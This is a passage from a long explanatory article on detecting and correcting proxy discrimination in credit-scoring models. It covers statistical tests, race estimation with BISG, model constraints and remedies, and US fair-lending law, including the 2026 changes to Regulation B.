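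Tests of single features also miss combinations. A postcode, an occupation and a type of bank account might each be a weak predictor of race but together predict it quite accurately. Sharma acknowledges this limit and leaves such combinations to tests for disparate impact.

### Proxy use: association plus influence

A feature that reveals group membership matters only if the model uses it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define "proxy use" by two conditions: part of the model's calculation is strongly associated with the protected group, and changing that part's result can change the decision.

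They explain the definition with a bank that decides on home loans in a segregated city:

- The bank uses race directly. This is the obvious case.
- The bank accepts applicants from mostly white zip codes and rejects those from mostly Black ones. The zip-code rule predicts race and determines the decision, so this is proxy use.
- The bank accepts a mixture of white and Black zip codes, perhaps because they are suburban. An applicant's zip code still reveals race, but the bank's rule does not, so this is not proxy use.
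- The bank accepts applicants from white zip codes and also those from Black zip codes who have little interest in a loan. Offers may now be equally common in both groups, but the bank still uses zip codes to sort people by race.

The last case shows why comparing approval rates is not enough. To find the hidden step, the auditor needs to see the model's code as well as its decisions.

Datta and colleagues measure the influence of one part of a model by replacing its output with its output for a randomly chosen applicant and counting how often the decision changes. If half of a bank's applicants own their homes, and the bank accepts every owner and rejects every renter, replacing each applicant's housing status with that of a randomly chosen applicant changes half of the decisions.

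With their method, a person still has to decide which proxy uses are wrong by judging whether a business need justifies them. They mention hair style, which US law does not treat as a proxy for race even when the two are highly correlated, because people choose it.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the idea to linear regression. A part of the model, P, can include any fraction of each feature's contribution to the prediction:

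P = a1b1x1 + a2b2x2 + ... + akbkxk, where each a is between 0 and 1

association = (correlation between P and the protected characteristic)²

influence = variance of P / variance of the prediction

Fractions of a feature's contribution matter because half of one feature's contribution, combined with all of another's, may be more strongly associated with race than either feature alone. There are infinitely many such combinations, but software can search in under a second for the most influential one whose association with race exceeds a chosen level.

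Yeom and colleagues tried the method on policing data, training a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 features and searching it for proxies for racial composition. The strongest single feature had an association of 0.73 with racial composition. A combination of 58 features had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Someone who checked the features one by one would therefore have underestimated how well the model could track race.

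In the same model, another combination had an influence of 14.5, so it varied far more than the prediction. This is possible because other features cancelled most of its effect. A credit model could produce a similar result if it had near-duplicate balance features with coefficients of opposite sign. It is debatable whether a proxy does any harm when the rest of the model cancels it.

The method also lets an auditor exempt a feature whose use they consider legitimate. Yeom and colleagues approximated a Chicago police model that predicts who is at risk of being involved in a shooting. After they exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy for race had an association above 0.033. A credit auditor might exempt income, but the method allows only one exemption.

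Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. In the model that contains only housing, the association is 0.31², or about 0.10, and the influence is 1, so housing counts as a proxy even though it passes Sharma's test. But the result would be the same if renters defaulted 3 points more often in every group and group membership had no effect. A finding of proxy use therefore shows that the model relies on a feature linked to the group, but not whether the feature's weight comes from that link.

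### Testing outcomes and tracing them to features

Another approach starts from a difference between groups in the model's decisions and looks for the features responsible. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, first test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. They can compare the groups' approval rates among all applicants, among those with similar risk profiles, or among those who turned out to be good borrowers.

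If the test finds a difference, they draw a fairness partial dependence plot. As in ordinary partial dependence, they set one feature to the same value for every borrower, but they then repeat the fairness test on the resulting decisions. If the difference is no longer statistically significant at some value, they call the feature a "candidate variable", a possible source of the unfairness.

Hurlin and colleagues applied the method to the German Credit data. Without gender as a feature, most of their models passed, but a neural network did not. A decision tree that had passed also failed after they slightly changed the ranges of settings that the software searched. In the tree that failed, they found six candidate variables: the loan's duration and purpose, credit history, savings, checking account status, and whether the borrower had a telephone.

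Having a telephone was only weakly related to both gender and default, so a screen based on correlation would probably have missed it. When the researchers recorded everyone as having no telephone, the p-value for the difference in approval rates rose from 0.02 to 0.52, while the AUC for predicting default fell only from 0.839 to 0.833.

These results illustrate the method but provide little evidence about gender, because the 310 people whom Hurlin and colleagues count as women appear to be the mislabelled group that was mostly male. The researchers also tested the models on the same 1,000 loans used to train them.

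Their second test is more reliable. It uses 25,983 of the Taiwanese credit-card customers, with a third set aside for testing. Most models passed, but boosted trees and a neural network approved men and women at significantly different rates. For the boosted trees, setting one payment amount to the same value for everyone removed the significant difference, and the AUC fell only from 0.770 to 0.767.

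A candidate variable is not necessarily a proxy. Suppose a lender uses the housing model and approves anyone with a predicted default risk below 14 percent. It approves all owners and no renters, which means 29 percent of group members and 62 percent of non-members. If everyone's housing is set to "own", the lender approves every applicant, so the difference in approval rates disappears and housing becomes a candidate variable. Housing would become a candidate whether renters are actually riskier or renting merely stands in for the group. Similarly, in the German data, setting checking account status to one particular value made the tree approve everyone.

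Huang and Hooker criticise fairness tests like these because a statistically insignificant result does not show that a model is fair. Suppose a lender approves 72 percent of non-members and 68 percent of members, a gap of 4 points, and a regulator tolerates a gap of up to 5.

| Applicants in each group | Significance test | Plausible range for the gap | Test against the 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
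| 200 | No significant difference | −3.5 to 11.5 points | Insufficient information |
| 20,000 | Significant difference | 3.2 to 4.8 points | Pass |

The lender passes the significance test when there is little evidence, but fails it when there is good evidence that the gap is within the limit. Huang and Hooker prefer equivalence testing, which requires the lender to show that the gap is small enough. Equivalence testing is better for an audit, though someone still has to justify the 5-point limit.

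### Upstart's within-group test

Comparing borrowers within the same group comes closest to showing the source of a feature's weight. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes how the company screens features this way.

Upstart explains the idea with first names. Suppose applicants called James and Mary repay less often than those called Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were popular names in the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica in the 1990s, so the names may simply indicate age. If so, they should not predict repayment among people of the same age.

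The company first measures how well a feature predicts default or early repayment among all applicants, then measures it again within one demographic group. It combines the two results into a "normalized proxy score". A high score means the feature still predicts well within the group, and a low score suggests a proxy.

This test distinguishes between the two histories behind the housing model. Housing scores low if only group membership matters, and high if renters are 3 points riskier in every group.

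The screen may miss some problems, however, such as a feature whose direction reverses within groups. In the example where owners are 1 point riskier within each group, they look 2 points safer overall. A score that compared only the sizes of these two gaps would suggest that half of the feature's predictive power survives, even though its direction has reversed. Upstart does not publish the formula or the cut-offs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the score accounts for direction.

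Upstart also tests features without a model. This lets it catch a proxy that a future model might learn to use, but the result may not apply to a model with other features. For example, housing might lose its predictive power within a group when tested alone, but have no proxy weight in a model that includes income, because income accounts for the difference between the groups.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

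Most of these tests require data on group membership, but US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages. Auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / sum of the same product over all races

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, usually taken from census data. P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in area g.

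Suppose 50 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 45 percent are white and 5 percent belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black people in the country, 1 of every 100,000 white people and 2 of every 100,000 others.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Residents per 100,000 of the group | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
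| Black | 0.50 | 4 | 2.00 | 78% |
| White | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 4% |

If the figures for Black and white residents were swapped, the same applicant would have a 21 percent probability of being Black and a 75 percent probability of being white. The auditor can assign each person to the most likely group or use the probabilities as weights. A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

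The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, since relatives with the same surname often live near one another.

US regulators used such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether estimates of race were reliable enough to support large penalties.

### How estimated race distorts an audit

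*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (March 2026) tests these estimates on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. BIFSG correctly classified 81 percent of all voters, including 91 percent of white voters but only 65 percent of Black voters. It labelled most of the misclassified Black voters as white.

Such errors can make a real proxy look like a legitimate feature. Suppose an auditor examines the example in which housing has no effect of its own. The estimates miss 35 percent of group members and label 7 percent of non-members as members, as they did for Black voters in North Carolina. If these errors are unrelated to housing, the auditor sees the following default rates:

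| Estimated membership | Owners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Members | 17.0% | 19.0% |

Renters appear about 2 points riskier than owners in both groups, although the true difference is zero. Adding estimated group membership to the model lowers the weight on renting from 3 points to 1.9, so the auditor would attribute only about a third of the original weight to the proxy. In a within-group test like Upstart's, which relies on BISG, housing would appear to keep almost two-thirds of its predictive power.

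Estimated race can also exaggerate differences between groups. The North Carolina study matched voters with average car-insurance premiums for their zip code, age and gender. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by estimated race. Misclassification alone would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, because many of the people labelled Black were white.

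The likely reason is that the errors depend on where people live. BIFSG is more likely to label a white person as Black in a mostly Black neighbourhood. If premiums there are high, that person adds a high premium to the average for people labelled Black. With controls for age, gender and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by estimated race ($2.27) than by self-reported race ($1.74).

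The size of this distortion may not carry over to loans. Every premium in the study is an average for a zip code, which makes location unusually important. A lender that does not consider location might see less exaggeration, or none.

Sharma proposes a correction for tests that look for concentrated membership. Suppose the estimates give members an average membership probability of 0.9 and non-members 0.1. A region where 95 percent of people are members would appear to be 86 percent members (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86), so the auditor should lower a 95 percent threshold to 86 percent. The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the feature, so it fails for zip codes, which BISG uses, and is doubtful for home ownership, which varies widely between neighbourhoods.

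An auditor can avoid some of these problems by using recorded race where it exists, as the Federal Reserve did in its study of credit scores. US law requires mortgage lenders to collect this information. For other loans, a trusted third party could hold the demographic data and run the tests without revealing anyone's race to the lender. If only estimates are available, the auditor can at least measure their errors separately for owners and renters, using a sample of people whose race is known.

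## Changing a model that has an odd or proxy feature

A lender that finds an odd sign or a proxy can constrain the feature's direction, remove the feature, adjust its values or its weight, or train a different model. Each remedy raises some borrowers' predicted risk and lowers others'. None of them repairs faulty data. If someone swapped the codes for "own" and "rent", the lender should correct the codes and retrain the model.

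### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint is a training rule that lets a feature move the prediction in only one direction. For instance, a lender might require that owning a home never raises predicted risk.

In logistic regression, the rule limits a coefficient. Among the 2,000 invented borrowers, ownership has a coefficient of +0.29 when the model includes income. If the lender forbids positive values, the training procedure chooses zero, because the fit gets worse the further the coefficient moves from +0.29. The model then predicts the average default rate of each income band:

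| Borrowers | Actual default rate | Constrained prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 high-income owners | 6% | 5.7% | −0.3 points |
| 200 high-income renters | 4.5% | 5.7% | +1.2 points |
| 200 low-income owners | 25% | 21% | −4 points |
| 800 low-income renters | 20% | 21% | +1 point |

The constraint favours owners over renters, but its effect on access to credit depends on the cut-off. If the lender rejects anyone above 22 percent, the 200 low-income owners now get loans. If the cut-off is 20.5 percent, the 800 low-income renters lose their loans and nobody gains one.

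In boosted trees, the software applies the rule at each split. It discards any split on ownership that would give owners a higher value than renters, and it must also stop later splits from reversing that order. If a split gives owners −0.05 and renters +0.05 on the log-odds scale, the software can use the midpoint, 0, as a ceiling for all later values on the owners' side and a floor for those on the renters' side. The sum of the trees satisfies the rule if every tree does.

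The direction then holds for every applicant, not just on average. In the variant where low-income owners default at 18.5 percent, constrained trees could still score low-income owners as safer than low-income renters, and would give owners and renters the same score only in the high-income band.

### How much accuracy constraints cost

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used three software libraries to train boosted-tree models on five public datasets, with and without monotonicity constraints. The constraints followed economic reasoning, such as requiring predicted risk to rise with the number of late payments. As a check, Koklev also trained models with every constraint reversed. The table shows the loss in AUC as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC, so a fall from 0.800 to 0.792 is a loss of 1 percent.

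| Dataset | Training records | Constrained features | AUC loss | AUC loss with reversed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | About 3.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 5.6% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit (US consumers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 21.2% |
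| LendingClub | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | 9.7% |

Constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The Polish models got worse by the most, and their predicted probabilities worsened more than their rankings. Their Brier score, a standard measure of error in the probabilities, rose by about 13 percent, which matters to a lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates. Koklev suggests that the Polish models had too many constraints for so few records. This is plausible, but five datasets are too few to rule out other explanations.

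A small loss of accuracy does not show that a constraint is right. Koklev reversed all the constraints at once, including those on strong features such as credit scores, but even a wrong constraint on a weak feature reduces accuracy only slightly. For the 2,000 borrowers, preventing the model from treating ownership as raising risk lowers the AUC from 0.677 to 0.665. This 1.7 percent loss is within the range for constraints that Koklev considers correct.

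A constraint can also fit the data well because of a coding error. Someone relying on the old German Credit documentation would take higher instalment codes to mean heavier instalments, and so require risk to rise with the code. The constraint would fit the data, although higher codes actually mean lighter instalments.

Koklev advises lenders to constrain only features whose direction is clear and to leave ambiguous ones, such as age, unconstrained. Home ownership is also ambiguous, because its direction among Prosper's borrowers depended on whether local house prices were rising or falling.

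### Who gains and loses under constraints

*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) compared boosted-tree models of LendingClub loans with and without constraints. The constraints pulled individual borrowers' predicted risk towards the average. Predicted risk fell more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which explains why the constrained model was slightly less accurate.

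Two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, write in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, an article for a general audience, that the borrowers whose predicted risk started low and went up were often younger people with higher incomes. They warn that such shifts may affect some demographic groups more than others.

Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would "in principle" not harm people's access to credit. This is only partly reassuring. A safe borrower whose predicted risk rises from 4 to 6 percent will probably still get a loan, but a lender that prices by risk will charge more for it. Near the cut-off, a small shift in predicted risk can change the decision, as it did for the 800 low-income renters.

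### A corrected sign can leave a proxy in place

Constraining a feature's direction does not address where its weight comes from, which is what makes a proxy a problem. In the version of the proxy example where owners are 1 point riskier than renters within each group, a model without group membership scores owners as 2 points safer. The model already obeys a rule that owning must never raise risk, so adding the rule leaves the full proxy weight of 3 points in place.

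Even a constraint that changes the model may only move the weight from one proxy to another. If the lender forces the coefficient on home ownership to zero, training can put the same weight on a mortgage account or a property-tax record. The ownership coefficient would no longer look odd, but the model would treat people almost exactly as before.

### Removing features

Deleting a feature has the same limitation, because correlated features take over its weight. The lender can delete the correlated features too, but then the model also loses information about default that is unrelated to the group.

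Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability*, propose a test for deciding which features to remove. They first choose "fundamentals", such as income, debts and credit scores, that a lender may legitimately use. They then split every other feature into two parts:

feature = part that the fundamentals predict + remainder

If the remainder differs between men and women, the feature carries information about gender beyond its link to the fundamentals, and the lender should exclude it. The researchers applied this test to 307,321 consumer loans from a lender in Eastern Europe. Applicants who gave an office phone number were less likely to default, but women gave one less often than men with similar fundamentals. The feature therefore counted against women and failed the test. The feature for working as a driver or security guard also failed, but it counted against men.

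Excluding the features that failed the test would have reduced the predictive performance of this lender's model only slightly. A model with only the fundamentals had an AUC of 0.722, and adding all the other features, including those that might have passed the test, raised it to 0.743.

The test's weak point is that it exempts every feature on the list of fundamentals. The list includes home ownership, which had no statistically significant relationship with default once the model included the other fundamentals. A lender could therefore keep a feature that is linked to a protected group and adds almost nothing to the prediction.

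### Lending without gender data

Removing the protected characteristic itself can hurt the group that the removal is meant to protect. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply, all with three years of work experience. The men have a 12 percent chance of default and the women 6 percent. A model that uses experience but not gender predicts 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 6% = 10.8 percent for all of them. With a cut-off of 10 percent, the lender rejects the women even though their actual risk is 6 percent.

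Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, found that removing gender from a logistic model for car loans lowered women's acceptance rate relative to men's and left the model's accuracy virtually unchanged. A European bank made the loans between 2003 and 2009. Slightly more than a quarter of the borrowers were women, and 1.3 percent of them missed two monthly payments in a row, compared with 1.82 percent of men.

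The bank would therefore have had little financial reason to prefer either model, but the choice mattered to its female applicants. Andreeva and Matuszyk also removed the features associated with gender, as a strict reading of equal treatment might require. That made the model significantly less accurate.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) compared legal regimes in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* by simulating a lender with public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. In one regime, the lender could use gender in its model, as in Singapore. In another, it could collect gender but not use it to decide on applications, as in the European Union. In a third, it could neither collect gender nor use it, as in the United States. Ovchinnikov's INSEAD Knowledge article *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* reports that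 withholding gender increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and lowered profits by about 0.25 percent.

"Discrimination" here means the gap between the shares of approved women and approved men who repay. If approved women repay more often, the lender has probably held them to a stricter standard. But the gap can also arise when more of the women are far below the cut-off. An increase of 2.8 times does not show how large the gap was to begin with.

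MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) also reported preliminary results from a study in which separate models for men and women gave most women more credit. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, adding race and gender to the model would help women but lower the approval rate for Black applicants. Leaving out a characteristic hurts groups that are safer than the model's other features suggest and helps groups that are riskier than those features suggest, so findings about women do not apply to every protected group.

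### Using gender in training only

A lender that is allowed to collect gender but not to use it in decisions can rebalance its training data. If it counts each of the 20 women four times, half the applicants with three years' experience appear to be women, and the model predicts a 9 percent default risk for all of them. The lender then approves everyone, including men whose risk is 12 percent. INSEAD Knowledge reports that, for this reason, rebalancing generally reduces both discrimination and profits.

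Kelley and colleagues also tested a model that predicts gender from other features. It was right up to 91 percent of the time, and using its predictions in lending decisions reduced discrimination by almost 70 percent and raised profits by 0.15 percent. A lender with less informative data could not expect these results, as the attempt to recover gender from the Taiwanese card records shows. The prediction is also a proxy for gender that the lender has built, so using it where the law forbids the use of gender exposes the lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

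### Estimating with the group and predicting without it

In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to keep a feature but remove its proxy weight. The lender includes group membership when it estimates the weights, so that the other features' weights don't absorb the effect of membership. It then scores every applicant using the average value for membership. The Federal Reserve had used a similar approach to measure proxy effects in credit scores.

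Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, also trains the model with race but changes the last step by scoring every applicant as if they were white. Lam designed this method for alternative data, such as education or postcode, which lenders often avoid because it may be a proxy for race.

In the proxy example, non-members' default rate is 10 percent for renters and 11 percent for owners, and members' rates are 10 points higher. With equal numbers of owners and renters, 35 percent of all borrowers are members. The remedies then give these predictions:

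| Remedy | Renters | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| None (model without group membership) | 15% | 13% |
| Forbid ownership to raise risk | 15% | 13% |
| Remove ownership | 14% | 14% |
| Pope and Sydnor | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| Lam, scoring everyone as a non-member | 10% | 11% |

Only the last two methods recover the true 1-point difference between owners and renters. They rank borrowers in the same order here, but the rankings could differ in a model where ownership matters more for one group than for another. Lam's version predicts far too few defaults overall, so the lender would have to raise all of its predictions before setting prices.

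Pope and Sydnor's correction to the weight on ownership lowers predicted risk for renters and raises it for owners. Because most group members rent, their average predicted risk falls from 14.4 to 13.8 percent, although their actual default rate is about 20 percent. Non-members' average prediction rises from 13.8 to 14.1 percent, although their actual rate is below 11 percent. The correction moves both groups' average predictions further from their actual default rates because the proxy had carried some real information about who would default.

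Lam tested the causal method on a US survey of mortgage borrowers. Removing race and the 89 features (out of 1,012) whose correlation with being Black exceeded 0.05 in either direction made the model significantly less accurate. Keeping those features and scoring everyone as white recovered most of the lost accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours Lam's method, because 0.05 is a very strict threshold and a lender would rarely remove so many features.

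The method also needs enough white borrowers with each value of a feature. If almost no white borrowers attended a historically Black college, the model cannot separate the effect of the college from that of race, and Lam would remove that value. Controlling for race also does not make the remaining weight causal, since family wealth, for example, could still affect both education and default.

### Why the law is an obstacle

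One of Bartlett and colleagues' two objections to Pope and Sydnor's correction is that it works only on average, whereas the law protects individuals. That is a weak reason to single out this correction, because every credit model predicts from averages. Andreeva and Matuszyk point out that nobody can estimate a probability from a single person's record.

They also object that the correction is illegal. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding firefighters' promotion exam results because of the racial pattern in them. The comparison is debatable because New Haven discarded the results of people who had already taken the exam, while Pope and Sydnor's method sets the weights before anyone applies.

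US credit rules are a more direct obstacle. Lam argues that scoring everyone as white treats all applicants alike, but acknowledges that Regulation B, the main US rule on credit discrimination, may not allow it. The rule bars lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", and training a model with race as an input may count as considering it.

### Sharma's feature adjuster

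Sharma proposes changing the values of a feature that fails the test for concentrated group membership. In a simple version, the lender could trim the feature. For example, if only older people have credit histories longer than 40 years, the lender could record those histories as 40 years.

The adjuster learns a separate correction for each applicant from the features that passed the test:

adjusted value = original value + correction

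Training looks for corrections that minimise:

highest group share in any region of the feature + λ × size of the corrections

A small λ permits large corrections, which hide group membership better but discard more information about default. The model needs data on group membership for training but not for scoring applicants.

In simulations, Sharma compared adjusting a proxy with removing it. For proxies that predicted the outcome strongly, keeping the original feature gave an AUC 0.042 to 0.051 higher than removing it. The adjusted feature retained 68 to 90 percent of that gain and always passed the test. For proxies that predicted the outcome only weakly, it retained 39 to 137 percent, but the gains were so small and the runs so few that these percentages mean little.

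The trade-off was clearer in the Californian census data, where education had counted as a proxy for one racial category. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Lowering the racial category's highest share from 29 to 24 percent kept 89 percent of education's contribution to accuracy. Lowering it to 14 percent, close to the category's share of the whole sample, kept 51 percent. Adding random noise to education until the highest share fell to 14 percent removed the whole contribution. Sharma has not published a test on loan defaults.

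The adjuster can leave proxy weight in place because it changes only features that fail the test. Renting passes the test even in the example where all its weight comes from its link to the group.

The correction also makes decisions harder to explain, because it depends on an applicant's other features. Two people with equally long credit histories can have different adjusted values. A lender that gave "length of credit history" as a reason for rejection would be referring to an adjusted value that isn't in the applicant's file.

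### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can look for a different model that predicts about as well but has a smaller effect on a protected group, instead of repairing one feature. Fair-lending specialists call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. The lender decides what the model should predict, trains many versions with different features and settings, and compares their accuracy and approval rates. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by that of other applicants.

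Some methods address proxy discrimination during training. In adversarial debiasing, a second model learns to predict each applicant's group from the first model's scores, and training penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. Other methods adjust the scores after training.

A search for an alternative model can succeed because many models predict almost equally well. For example, Hurlin and colleagues removed a significant gender gap in approvals from a model of the Taiwanese card data with hardly any loss of accuracy.

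The dispute is about larger losses. Suppose a search produces these models:

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.780 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.778 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.680 | 0.95 |

Few people would defend choosing A over B, so the harder choice is between B and C. Sharma describes an argument that a lender may reject an alternative that fails its "business objective", however the lender defines it. On this view, the lender can reject C because C predicts default much less well.

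Bartlett and colleagues imagine a lender whose model uses only cash-flow data and has an AUC of 0.68. They ask whether a court would let the lender raise the AUC to 0.78 by adding thousands of proxies, and only then look for the least discriminatory version. They think the lender would still have to justify using the proxies, even after that search. The objection is sound in principle, since otherwise a lender could use any feature that improved accuracy. But the actual gap in AUC in their Eastern European data was about 0.02, so lenders may often give up less accuracy by leaving out proxies than the example suggests.

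AUC is also a poor measure of what a lender gives up, because it barely reflects errors like those in the audit by Coots and colleagues. A lender should therefore compare expected losses and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities within each group. Before it sees the candidate models, it should decide how much it is willing to give up.

A search based on approval rates can even introduce a counter-intuitive direction. White Americans are more likely than Black Americans to own homes, so a model that scores owners as riskier will tend to narrow the approval gap between the two groups. If two models are about equally accurate, the search could favour the one that penalises owners. The lender would then have a smaller disparity but would need to explain to some rejected owners why owning a home counted against them.

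## What the law asks of lenders

US law sets the direction of a few features, such as age, but not of home ownership. It also limits the use of proxies, though a federal rule loosened those limits in July 2026. Some states and the European Union require more of lenders.

The main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B.

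### Directions that Regulation B sets

The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age as a feature, but not to count it against applicants who are 62 or older. If the system awards points by age band, these applicants must receive at least as many points as the most favoured younger band.

Suppose repayment data support 10 points for applicants under 30, 28 points for those aged 30 to 61 and 22 points for those aged 62 or older. The lender must still give the oldest group at least 28 points. In a boosted-tree model, age could raise predicted risk for some older applicants and lower it for others. A monotonic constraint that never lets predicted risk rise with age would prevent the increases, but it would also constrain the model for people under 62, for whom the regulation sets no direction.

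The rule concerns age itself and sets no direction for features linked to age, such as home ownership or the average age of a person's accounts.

Regulation B also restricts how lenders treat several other features:

| Feature | What the lender may and may not do |
|---|---|
| Part-time work | May not treat it as a negative that an applicant's only earnings come from a part-time job |
| Pension income | May consider whether it will continue, but may not discount it for being a pension |
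| Telephone | May consider whether the home has one, but not whether the listing is in the applicant's name |
| Marital status | Must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards |
| Immigration status | May consider it |
| Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | May not consider them, with narrow exceptions |

A lender could not copy all the German Credit features into a US model. The regulation would bar the feature that combines sex and marital status. It might also bar the telephone feature, which records whether customers had a phone registered in their own name.

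### What a rejection notice must reveal

A lender that rejects a complete application has 30 days to notify the applicant. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, requires the lender to disclose every principal reason for the rejection. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit.

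But the lender does not have to describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A lender can therefore give just "length of residence" as a reason in a notice, and comply with the rule without disclosing a counter-intuitive sign. A homeowner who reads "housing status" might still guess that the model scores renters more favourably, because there are few alternatives.

Congress seems to have wanted more than this. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which said that consumers should benefit from learning that the reason was, for example, "their short residence in the area", where "short" shows the direction.

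The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons, both of which compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

This wording does not settle whether the industry's points-below-maximum method gives results similar enough to those from a comparison with the average applicant. In the invented scorecard that takes 20 points from owners, the two methods shared three of their four reasons, but only the comparison with the average applicant listed housing, as the fourth reason. A lender with an odd feature could check whether the feature is missing from its notices only because of the method it chose.

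In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons also applies to decisions based on complex algorithms. The circulars were guidance on existing rules, so the duty does not depend on them. It comes from Regulation B, and the 2026 amendments left the provisions on notices untouched, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.)

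### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". A lender could defend a practice that had a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that less harmful means could not reasonably meet that need as well. According to the regulation's commentary, lenders could also face challenges under this test over neutral factors in their credit-scoring systems.

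The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this language. The agency proposed the change in November 2025, after a presidential order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposing it, and adopted the rule as proposed. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

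Disparate treatment remains illegal. Under the new commentary, it includes using neutral criteria that function as proxies for protected characteristics, if someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those characteristics.

The test is therefore the lender's intention, not the feature's direction or the source of its weight. In the earlier proxy example, all of renting's weight came from its link with a protected group. The rule forbids using renting if the lender chose it to disadvantage that group, but not if software found the pattern and nobody noticed. The second case is still proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense.

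The hard case is a lender that tests the feature, learns that its weight comes entirely from group membership and keeps it because it improves predictions. The rule does not specify whether knowing about this effect amounts to intending it. The CFPB declined to state what evidence would prove disparate treatment and left that to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep using estimates of applicants' race to check their own compliance. Given this uncertainty, a lender might conclude that it is safer not to run the test.

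### The argument over the statute

The CFPB bases the change mainly on the wording of ECOA, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and the other listed characteristics. Other civil-rights laws also refer to the consequences of a practice. The main employment law bars practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act bars those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court relied on such phrases when it allowed disparate-impact claims under those laws. ECOA has no such phrase, and the CFPB says its predecessor, the Federal Reserve Board, inferred the effects test only from the legislative history.

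Critics have a good answer in section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids lenders and others to "discriminate against any person" in property transactions because of race and certain other traits. That section has no phrase about consequences either, but the Supreme Court said in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the section allows disparate-impact claims.

The CFPB replies that the section containing 805(a) also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected traits, and that this exemption would be pointless if the law covered only disparate treatment. It finds no similar evidence in ECOA, whose exemptions let lenders do things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a scoring system.

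Both sides also argue about these points:

- **Punitive damages.** In setting them, courts consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional". Critics infer that a lender can violate the Act unintentionally. The CFPB says the phrase may refer to degrees of intent.
- **Legislative history.** A 1976 Senate report says that courts may look at the effects of a creditor's practices. Supporters of the rule object that Congress wrote the key wording two years earlier. This is a weak objection, because Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976.
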